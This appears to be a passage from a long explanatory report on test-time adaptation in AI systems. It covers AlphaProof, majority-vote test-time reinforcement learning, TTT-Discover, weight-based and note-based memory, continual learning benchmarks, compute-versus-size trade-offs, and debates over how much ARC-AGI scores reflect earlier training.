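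Rute (2024), posting on a forum for Lean users, relayed examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in an interview. AlphaProof might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit. The model can prove some of these easier statements, and the update reinforces the successful attempts. If the full proof needs similar steps, the model is then more likely to find them. An easier version may not help, but Lean checks each proof, so the model is never rewarded for an invalid one.

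AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants had nine hours over two sessions, while the systems took up to three days on some problems. People had also translated the problems into Lean beforehand. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of training during the contest from the effect of the weeks of preparation. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that other developers, including those of Kimina-Prover, have since used the technique.

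### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Many problems have no proof checker. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the model supply its own reward. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, although the method trains on a whole set of test questions rather than one. For each question the model writes 64 answers, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. An answer earns 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. With y\* as the majority answer, r as the reward and η as the learning rate, the update to the weights θ is:

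θ ← θ + η∇E[r(y, y\*)]

This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, the score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the result of training on the true answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The effect on AIME scores varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, rose from 51.7% to 69.2%, while Mistral-Nemo dropped from 0.8% to zero.

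In one experiment, a model trained with its own majority answers as labels had an average score more than 20 points above that of the original model's majority vote, so this training can do more than teach a model to repeat its original majority answers. The vote can improve along with the model, so later rounds may have better labels than earlier ones.

The method's success on AIME is also surprising, because the 7B model's majority answer was initially right on only 37% of questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong label still produces correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and the model's ten answers are 4, 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The software wrongly labels 4 as correct, but it still gives the other eight answers the right reward, zero, because they are also wrong. On AIME, 92% of the rewards were right at the start.

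That explains why a wrong majority does limited harm, but not how the model learns right answers. In the example, only the answer 4 becomes more likely. The useful learning presumably comes from questions where the majority is right, and some of it carries over to other questions. The researchers did find that training on one benchmark raised scores on others.

Part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, worse than on the medium ones, and its answers averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% and averaged 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably rambling or reaching the token limit, and it can gain many points just by learning to finish its answers. The score rose by only 16.8 points on the hardest problems, compared with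 45.4 on the easiest.

The method can also make a model worse. Suppose 40% of the answers to a question agree on the same mistake, 30% are correct and the rest are scattered. The average reward is 0.4, so the update makes the mistake more likely, with a strength of 0.6, and the correct answer less likely, with a strength of 0.4. In the next round the mistake has a larger share of the answers. Once every answer agrees, all the rewards equal the average, so learning stops and the model keeps giving the wrong answer.

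*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this spiral and proposes checking answers with a tool, so that a wrong answer doesn't win just because it is common. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most frequent answer is less reliable on complex problems, where a model most needs to adapt. As late as November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described it as an obstacle that there was no formal account of when to trust these labels. An outside check seems hard to replace, since a vote adds no information that the model didn't already have.

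### Looking for one exceptional solution

A running time or a numerical bound is a more informative reward than a pass or a fail, because it shows which of two imperfect attempts is better. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used such scores to search for record-breaking solutions to research and engineering problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for good results on average, but breaking a record requires only one excellent solution, even if every other attempt is terrible.

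Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore trains the model to maximise:

J = log E[exp(βR)]

Here R is an attempt's score, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose one version of the model always scores 1, and another scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 2 the other time. Their average scores are 1 and 0.65, so ordinary training would favor the first. With β = 5, J ÷ β is 1 for the first and 1.54 for the second, so TTT-Discover favors the second. A large β made training unstable early on, and a small one gave almost no reward for the tiny improvements that remained later. The software therefore adjusts β during training by limiting how far each update can move the model.

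TTT-Discover also saves its earlier solutions and starts new attempts from them. It picks the saved solution s with a high value of:

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score reached by starting from s, P(s) is larger for solutions that rank well, n(s) counts how often the search has built on s, and T is the total number of times it has built on any solution. The constant c sets the balance between promising solutions and those the search has rarely built on.

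For their main results, the researchers trained a small adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, over 50 rounds of 512 attempts. A run cost about $500, or two cents an attempt. They compared each run with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without this training.

| Problem | Better | Best human result | Best earlier AI | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
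| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 processor (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder geometry contest | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
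| Denoising gene-activity data | Higher | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Erdős' problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches with a frozen model, had improved on the best human result, and TTT-Discover improved on the previous record by 16 times as much. However, independent attempts without any learning had already achieved three eighths of TTT-Discover's improvement.

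TriMul is a calculation used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The organisers of the TriMul contest said that the winning code used much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better. TTT-Discover fell short of the record on the second inequality, and in another programming contest its code was not statistically significantly better than the best human code. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the denoising result, cautioned that a better score on the benchmark may not lead to new biological insight.

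Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested how much the weight updates contributed on TriMul, using their own timing equipment:

| Weight updates | Starts from earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, favouring the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |
| Yes, favouring the average | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes, favouring the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

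Starting from earlier solutions made the biggest difference, and a frozen model can do that too. Weight updates achieved almost nothing alone and very little with the ordinary objective. But combined with saved solutions and the new objective, they cut the time from 2,061 to 1,203 microseconds, beating the best human time of 1,371. These results come from one problem with one run per version, so the proportions could easily differ elsewhere. On the denoising problem, OpenEvolve, which searches with a frozen model, scored 0.70, compared with TTT-Discover's 0.71.

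The method needs a score that can improve gradually, so it cannot yet handle problems where an attempt either succeeds or fails. It is also not designed to make the model better at anything else. The $500 pays for one solution, and training on the next problem starts again from the original weights.

### A memory made of weights

Most test-time adaptation is temporary in this way, so what a system learns on one task doesn't help it with the next. In continual learning, a system improves from a sequence of experiences while keeping what it learned earlier. This is hard for a neural network because the same weights are used for many tasks, so updating them for a new task can make the network worse at old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

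Some networks update part of their own weights as they read, and these show both how such a memory works and how it forgets. An ordinary attention layer stores a key and a value for every token, so each new token takes more work as the text gets longer. A test-time training layer instead keeps a small network, g, with weights W that stay the same size. At each token xₜ, gradient descent trains g to predict the token's value from its key:

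ℓₜ(W) = ‖g(θ_K xₜ; W) − θ_V xₜ‖²

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

The layer then outputs g(θ_Q xₜ; Wₜ), the updated network's response to the token's query. The tables θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q, which turn a token into its key, value and query, are learned during the main training and then stay fixed.

In the simplest case, W is one number and g multiplies the key by it. Suppose W starts at 0 and η is 0.5. If the first token has key 1 and value 3, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 3) × 1 = −6, so W becomes 3, and a query of 1 now returns 3. If a later token has key 1 and value 5, W becomes 5, which overwrites the 3. A larger network can store many associations separately, but its capacity is still limited.

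Titans, designed by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google, manages this room more actively. Its update is:

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ = (1 − αₜ)Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S carries part of each update forward, so a surprising passage keeps affecting the memory for a while. The term αₜ sets how much old memory to erase. During its main training, the network learns how to choose aₜ, ηₜ and αₜ for each token.

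Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the separate task of matching keys to values. Their model simply goes on learning to predict the next token, as it did in pre-training, with an update after every b tokens:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − (η ÷ b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the error in predicting token t, and b is about 1,000. Ordinary attention covers the most recent 8,000 tokens, and the updated weights have to hold whatever is useful from further back. The updates change only some layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of those layers is paired with a frozen layer to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

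The starting weights, W₀, were crucial. Normal pre-training finds weights that predict well without further changes. Tandon and colleagues instead updated the model on each text during training, then adjusted W₀ to reduce the errors the model made as it was being updated. In a small test without attention, a model trained this way did almost as well as full attention once it was updated on the text, while the same updates hardly helped a normally trained model.

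With three billion parameters, the model predicted text slightly better than a full-attention model at every length tested, up to 128,000 tokens. At that length it also read the text 2.7 times as fast. But when the researchers hid a number in 128,000 tokens of text, the full-attention model found it 86% of the time and the new model only 5%. The new model seems to keep the gist of what it reads, which is enough to predict text but not to recall exact details. It was also 3.4 times slower to train on short texts, where most training happens.

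This memory lasts for one long text. The model starts the next text from W₀, so the method lets it learn more within a task but carries nothing over to the next task.

### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, which makes changes to a model that are meant to last. Given a new passage, the model writes a "self-edit", training material based on the passage, such as a list of its implications. The software fine-tunes the model on this material and tests it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the self-edits that led to better results, so the model learns to write more useful training material.

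The researchers also applied a series of self-edits, and scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the model learned new ones. SEAL had no mechanism for retaining old knowledge, so this result is a baseline rather than the best self-editing could do. They suggest having the model write test questions while it can still see a passage, then using those questions to check later edits. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures the effect of each edit and rejects or shrinks the harmful ones. A strict gate protects old knowledge but lets the model learn less, and a permanent system would have to make that trade-off thousands of times.

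Forgetting is easier to manage in a narrow field. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied maintenance data from Bosch covering five years in which 25 product configurations entered production. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and storing all the past sensor data was impractical. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning. These models only predict when machines need maintenance, so they have much less to retain than a language model does.

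### Keeping notes instead

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and save what the system learns as text, as the best players of the ARC-AGI-3 games do. Adding a note doesn't overwrite the others, and people can read, correct or delete it. A company can also keep separate notes for each customer while running one model for everyone. As in the games, a note helps only if the system wrote down the right thing and can find it later. The system also has to be able to act on the note, and for skills such as riding a bicycle, written instructions are a poor substitute for practice.

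Keeping a record of past events is also different from learning from them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests supply a history in advance and ask questions about it, which measures whether a system can find information. Evidence of continual learning requires feedback that improves later behaviour. The paper also warns that a system may save its own mistaken reflections and later treat them as facts. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a test with 1,899 tasks in which models must apply invented laws, game rules and similar material from a supplied text. The test measures in-context learning well, but its tasks are independent, so it doesn't show whether models keep what they learn from one task to the next.

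### Is continual learning the real gap?

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning is the biggest limit on language models' usefulness at work. New employees may be of little use at first, but they improve over months by picking up context and learning from small failures. Patel compared teaching a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving notes on it to the next, who has never played.

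Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more radical case on Patel's podcast that September. He argued that language models imitate what people have written and have no goal, so nothing that happens can show they were wrong, and that a system that learned properly from experience would need no separate training phase. He and David Silver had earlier made a related argument for an "era of experience", which Zuo and colleagues cite as a motivation for TTRL.

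Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that a superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant student who can learn any job, rather than a worker who already knows them all. He also said that current models generalise far worse than people. If he is right, giving models somewhere to store experience won't be enough, because they will learn less from it than people would.

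The main reply is that long context windows and good notes can serve the same purpose without changing the weights. The near-perfect scores of frozen models on the ARC-AGI-3 games support this. But a job lasts much longer than a game. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token window in 20 hours, or two and a half working days. After that it has to summarise or select what to keep, and whether the reply holds depends on how well it does so.

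*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that standard benchmarks wipe a system's experience after every task, so they cannot show whether it improves. *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems a sequence of tasks that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase, the habits of an opponent or the way a disease spreads. Each system goes through the tasks twice, once with its memory intact and once without, and the difference between the two scores is its gain. For example, if a system solved 45% of the tasks with memory and 30% without, the 15-point gain would be due to learning rather than to what the model could already do.

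When *Continual Learning Bench* launched in June 2026, the best systems had a normalised gain of about 25%, according to Snorkel AI, which helped build the test. The simplest approach, leaving earlier experience in the context window, worked best, and systems built to manage memory did worse. Agents often drew too much from what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same gain, 0.241, with plain in-context learning as in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which cost about a quarter more to run.

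These results partly support both sides. Plain context is a stronger form of learning than the critics suggest. Better models also seem to use it better, since Snorkel AI reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable outperformed systems based on Opus and Sonnet. But the gains at launch were modest, and the agents' failures to reuse knowledge are what Patel complained about. The methods compared ranged from plain context to dedicated memory systems, so the results don't show whether updating the weights would have worked better.

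Updated weights and written notes may suit different kinds of information. In Tandon and colleagues' experiments, updated weights were good at absorbing the general character of a long text but very poor at retrieving a number from it, which a note would preserve exactly. The researchers expect long-term memory in the weights and short-term memory in attention to complement each other. A company that let each customer's model keep changing its weights would also have to check whether the changed models were still safe and competent. With notes, it could keep running the model it had tested.

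## How much of the ability to adapt comes from earlier training

Nearly every system that adapts well had extensive training before the test. A reasoning model gains knowledge in pre-training and learns to work through problems in reinforcement learning. At test time it reasons, takes notes or updates its weights, and its score depends on both this work and the earlier training.

Researchers can measure how much a score moves when they change one stage and leave the others alone, but they can't divide the score into separate contributions from each stage. When Moghe and Chin put a harness around DeepSeek V3.2, its score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 15.5% to 67.25%. That gain of about 52 points also depended on the model's training, because an untrained network in the same harness would score zero.

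| What changed | What stayed the same | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A harness at test time | DeepSeek V3.2's weights | 15.5% → 67.25% |
| Test-time training, with voting | Akyürek and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 | 18.3% → 47.1% |
| State kept between moves | GPT-6 Astra's weights | 62.7% → 99.9% |
| Twice as many synthetic practice puzzles | Li and colleagues' starting model, Llama 3.1 | 26.5% → 37.5% |
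| Practice on other puzzles | mvakde's transformer | 20% → 44% |

The Astra scores are for the ARC-AGI-3 games and the others are for ARC-AGI-1, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable across rows. Still, changes at test time and in preparation both made a large difference. The table has no row for reinforcement learning because outsiders seldom get to test a commercial model before and after this training.

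### What reinforcement learning adds

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. The problems had settings such as animals in a zoo, and their difficulty depended on the number of arithmetic operations. Pre-training covered problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to copies of the same model, using a different range of difficulty for each.

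The models were tested with one attempt per problem and with 128, counting a success if any attempt was right. The 128-attempt test shows whether a model can find a solution at all. On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved only the single-attempt results, so it made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model occasionally solved, also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved. Success within 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard brought no such gain.

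Another experiment varied the pre-training instead. The model learned problems of every length in one setting, but saw only two-operation problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. If the second setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, the model still failed to carry its skills over to it. If it had made up 1%, the model succeeded there even on problems with 20 operations.

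These models had 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the 1% threshold won't carry over to a commercial model. The overall pattern is more likely to apply. Reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but it needs some ability from pre-training to build on, because a model that fails every attempt gets no useful reward.

The stages also overlap in practice. Many developers add "mid-training", a phase between the other two that uses the pre-training method on material closer to the final tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that, with total computation held equal, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

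Even using extra thinking time is partly a trained skill. Some researchers tried to copy OpenAI's o1 by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish, or by capping the length of its answers. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that capping makes scores rise with length, as o1's do, only because shorter limits lower them. Models that learned to think longer during reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, exceeded their earlier best scores.

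### Trading model size for computation at test time

If a small model given more compute at test time can match a large one, that compute can replace some pre-training. Andy Jones measured this trade-off for the board game Hex in 2021. The best-known study of it in language models is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2024.

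They gave a small Google model, PaLM 2-S\*, competition mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The small model either revised its answers repeatedly or searched among partial solutions with the help of a second network that judged each step. To make the comparison fair, both models had the same total budget for training and use. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and to run, so the small model could multiply its computation per answer by:

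M + 1.5 × (M − 1) ÷ R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, while generating and checking an answer takes four, which gives the factor of 1.5. With M = 14 and R = 0.08, the small model gets about 258 times its usual computation per answer. If people use the model heavily, so that R = 11, the computation saved on training is spread over many more answers, and the multiplier is only about 16.

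The result depended on this ratio and on the difficulty of the questions. In relative terms, the small model with revisions was 21.6% more accurate on easy questions with light use and 37.2% less accurate on hard questions with heavy use. Searching with the step-by-step judge gave a gain of 19.1% and a loss of 52.9% in the same two cases. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of computation are not interchangeable one for one.

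The small model's success was also partly due to further training. Prompting a model to correct itself had largely failed, so the researchers fine-tuned it on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. Even then, revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, and the system needed a vote or a verifier to recover them. The researchers also didn't count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, which required sampling 2,048 answers per question. Since the large model got only one attempt, the experiment doesn't show how it would have done with the same help.

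Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model if they know it will get many attempts. They extended a standard formula for a model's error:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + G ÷ k^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, k is the number of attempts, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More attempts shrink only the last term, so in this formula they cannot remove the error that comes from a small network or too little data.

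A small model uses less compute per attempt, however. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the best small model had 37 million parameters and the larger model it was compared with had 455 million. Both were trained with the same amount of compute, which works out at about 3,100 training tokens per parameter for the small model and 21 for the larger one. The compute allowed for answering was enough for about 27 attempts by the small model and two by the larger one. The small model found the right answer 49.9% of the time and the larger one 27.3%.

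Such a result requires surprisingly little skill. If every question were equally hard, a model with a 2.5% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 27 attempts 49.5% of the time. The scoring also assumed a perfect verifier, when in practice something has to identify the correct attempt. All the models were small, with under a billion parameters. The study supports using the same amount of pre-training compute to train a smaller network on far more data, rather than reducing that compute.

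### When the exchange fails

Small models look less efficient when memory use is counted. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a model must keep rereading a stored record of its earlier tokens, and that this record shrinks much less than the model does. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes for the record, nearly three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes. In long chains of thought, processing this record can take 10 to 1,000 times the resources needed to use the parameters.

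When memory was counted, extra resources were better used on a larger Qwen3 model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then on longer reasoning or more attempts. The threshold was seven billion for another model family, so it isn't the same for all models. Roberts and colleagues counted only the computation that uses the parameters and tested tasks with short answers, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

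Extra attempts are also useless if the model has no chance of producing the right answer, or if there is no way to identify it. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which using extra computation at test time is better than using it for training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Moghe and Chin saw diminishing returns when they sampled more programs from the same set of ideas. It was better to use the computation to have more copies of the model look for patterns, which produced more varied ideas.

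The benefit of extra computation at test time also depends on the task. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) found that larger models usually translated better for the same computation, although a 14-billion-parameter model with eight attempts could match a 72-billion-parameter one. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that small models gained the most from extra computation and sometimes beat a model eight times larger, but that it lowered scores on tests of pure perception. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the common strategies under the same conditions and found that none was best everywhere.

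Developers can use both a large model and a lot of thinking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a larger model may use its thinking time better because it produces better and more varied candidates and judges them more accurately. The leading systems of 2026 combine extensive training with extensive computation at test time.

### Large and small models of one family

ARC Prize's results include several families of models that came out within weeks of each other. All of them reason before answering.

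| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 93.3% | – |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Haiku is Anthropic's cheapest tier, and Opus is the most expensive of these three. On ARC-AGI-2, Haiku failed 38.7% of the tasks and Opus failed 6.7%, so Haiku's reasoning at test time didn't make up for whatever Opus had gained in earlier training.

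This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes or training data, and the three models may have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. A developer may also train a small model on the output of a large one, which would pass on some of the benefit of scale. The listing also doesn't show how much reasoning each model used to get its score.

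Comparing model generations shows how much these other factors can matter. In December 2025, the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). Ten months later, Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3%. Anthropic's cheapest tier had overtaken its former flagship, so something besides model size must have improved.

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored almost identically on the grid puzzles, but on the games Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to adapt, the two models should have done about equally well on the games. The gap is partly due to scoring, which penalises wasted moves heavily, and the two models may have run on different harnesses. But a gap that large is hard to explain unless Sonnet's training prepared it much better for long interactive tasks.

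### The knowledge-coverage objection

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks earlier training explains a great deal of what reasoning models do. It says they succeed reliably in a field only when the underlying model has dense enough knowledge of that field and the answers can be checked. Chollet and colleagues cite the successes of 2025 in mathematics and programming contests, where both conditions hold. Zhang and colleagues found the same conditions in small-scale experiments, where models needed some earlier exposure to a setting and a reward they could sometimes earn.

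Chollet and colleagues contrast this with human reasoning, which they say is not tied to what a person knows. That seems too strong, since a person who has never studied law will reason badly about a contract. The contrast is more convincing for ARC puzzles, which need only ideas that small children have.

Concrete evidence that training had prepared a model for ARC comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colours. Its reasoning included the text "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours that ARC's displays use for 3 and 6, so the model must have learned the colour code in training and recognised the format.

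This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden task. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with much code and discussion. Knowing that 3 stands for green also doesn't help much in finding a rule. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with ARC raised the scores, but say they cannot quantify the effect or tell whether it was deliberate.

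To raise the scores, a developer could go well beyond collecting public tasks and train a model on millions of generated puzzles, as *ARC-AGI-3* describes. The hidden tasks would still be new, but they would come from much the same distribution as the practice tasks.

A hypothetical calculation shows why this works and where it might stop working. Suppose puzzles are built from 200 basic ideas, such as symmetry or counting, and each rule combines two of them. There are 19,900 possible pairs, so a million random puzzles would cover each pair about 50 times. The model would rarely encounter an unfamiliar combination and would have little need to adapt. If each rule combined three ideas, there would be 1,313,400 combinations, and about 47% of them would be missing from the million puzzles. The model would then have to combine familiar ideas in new ways, though it would have had plenty of practice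 at this.

NVARC's preparation is public, and about 94,000 of its practice puzzles were synthetic. It scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, six times the 4% that CompressARC scored without practising on other puzzles. But NVARC also used a pre-trained language model with about 50,000 times as many parameters as CompressARC, so the gap can't be attributed to the synthetic puzzles alone. Li and colleagues raised their score by 11 points when they doubled the number of synthetic puzzles, so such puzzles probably account for a good part of the gap.

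### Practice on the type of test

Training on material that resembles a test can distort comparisons even if no test question leaks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pre-training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

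The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics problems. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar material. Fine-tuning only the older models also recreated a gap like the original ones.

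The newer models seem to do better because they are better at the test format, not because they have memorised answers. On two other tests, one of science (also called ARC, but unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) and one of common sense, new and old models did equally well when scored by the probability they assigned to each answer. The newer models did better only when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

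Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. For ARC, that would mean fine-tuning each model on the same large set of puzzles. Outsiders can do this with open models, but not with most of the commercial models at the top of the leaderboard, because their weights are secret. So a higher ARC score may mean either that a model adapts better or that its developer gave it more relevant practice. Equal training would remove differences in practice, but it wouldn't show that what a model learned from practice is superficial, since someone who has solved thousands of puzzles may really be better at new ones.

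### Is adaptation itself a learned skill?

The opposing view is based on that last possibility and holds that scale and varied training teach a model how to adapt, as well as giving it knowledge. Raventós and colleagues' small transformers, for example, learned to work out new rules once their training was varied enough. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on moderately longer problems helped with much longer ones.

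The two views are hard to tell apart on the grid puzzles, because dense coverage and a learned ability to adapt would both produce high scores. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 should separate them better, because the designers deliberately gave those games different mechanics from the 25 public ones. Faisal reports that one competitor found that local scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

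The early results favoured the coverage view. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 7.78% on the games. Its skill with grids transferred poorly to the games, although the harness used at the time made the transfer look worse than it was.

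Then GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. The games were hidden, so Astra could not have memorised their rules, and its weights stayed fixed while it played. It must therefore have worked out each game's rules during the run, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the coverage view. But developers had known the format since March and could have generated thousands of similar games to train on. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a form of overfitting to guard against. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra covers how it played, but not what OpenAI had trained it on.

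Designers of learning tests try to control how much the training tasks have in common with the test tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether business agents improve with experience, has five training tasks and five test tasks in each group. It spreads basic rules across the training tasks and recombines them in the test tasks. If the training tasks demonstrated the test procedure, an agent could improve by reusing a template, and if the two sets shared nothing, failure wouldn't show that the agent was unable to learn. Outsiders don't know how much a commercial model's earlier training has in common with the tasks it is tested on.

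Scores from soon after a test appears are more informative, because developers have had little time to prepare. Early scores on both recent versions of ARC-AGI were very low. The released version of o3 scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in mid-2025, and the best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored 0.5%. Leading models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after about 16 months and on ARC-AGI-3 after about six. This fits the idea that success follows preparation. However, the foundation tries to build tests that people find easy and current AI finds hard, so low scores at launch partly reflect that design. A fairer test would use new formats that nobody had chosen because AI finds them hard.

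Some adaptation is possible without first learning from other tasks how to adapt. CompressARC and the one-puzzle-at-a-time version of mvakde's transformer had no pre-training, and each solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. But CompressARC scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine rules. Even the version of the transformer trained on about 1,000 puzzles scored only 7% there, which suggests that 1,000 puzzles are far too few to teach a small network how to combine rules.

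## Whether adaptation is the missing ingredient for general intelligence

By late 2026 the best AI systems could work out the hidden rules of a game in fewer moves than a typical successful human player, however much of that ability came from earlier training. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. But they still fail most of the freelance projects that a competent professional could finish, which suggests that adaptation was not the only thing AI lacked. If it were, these systems should be able to do almost any intellectual work that people can.

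### Necessary, sufficient or the last thing missing

Calling adaptation the missing ingredient can mean that no system is generally intelligent without it, that any system with it is generally intelligent, or that AI already had everything else it needed. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

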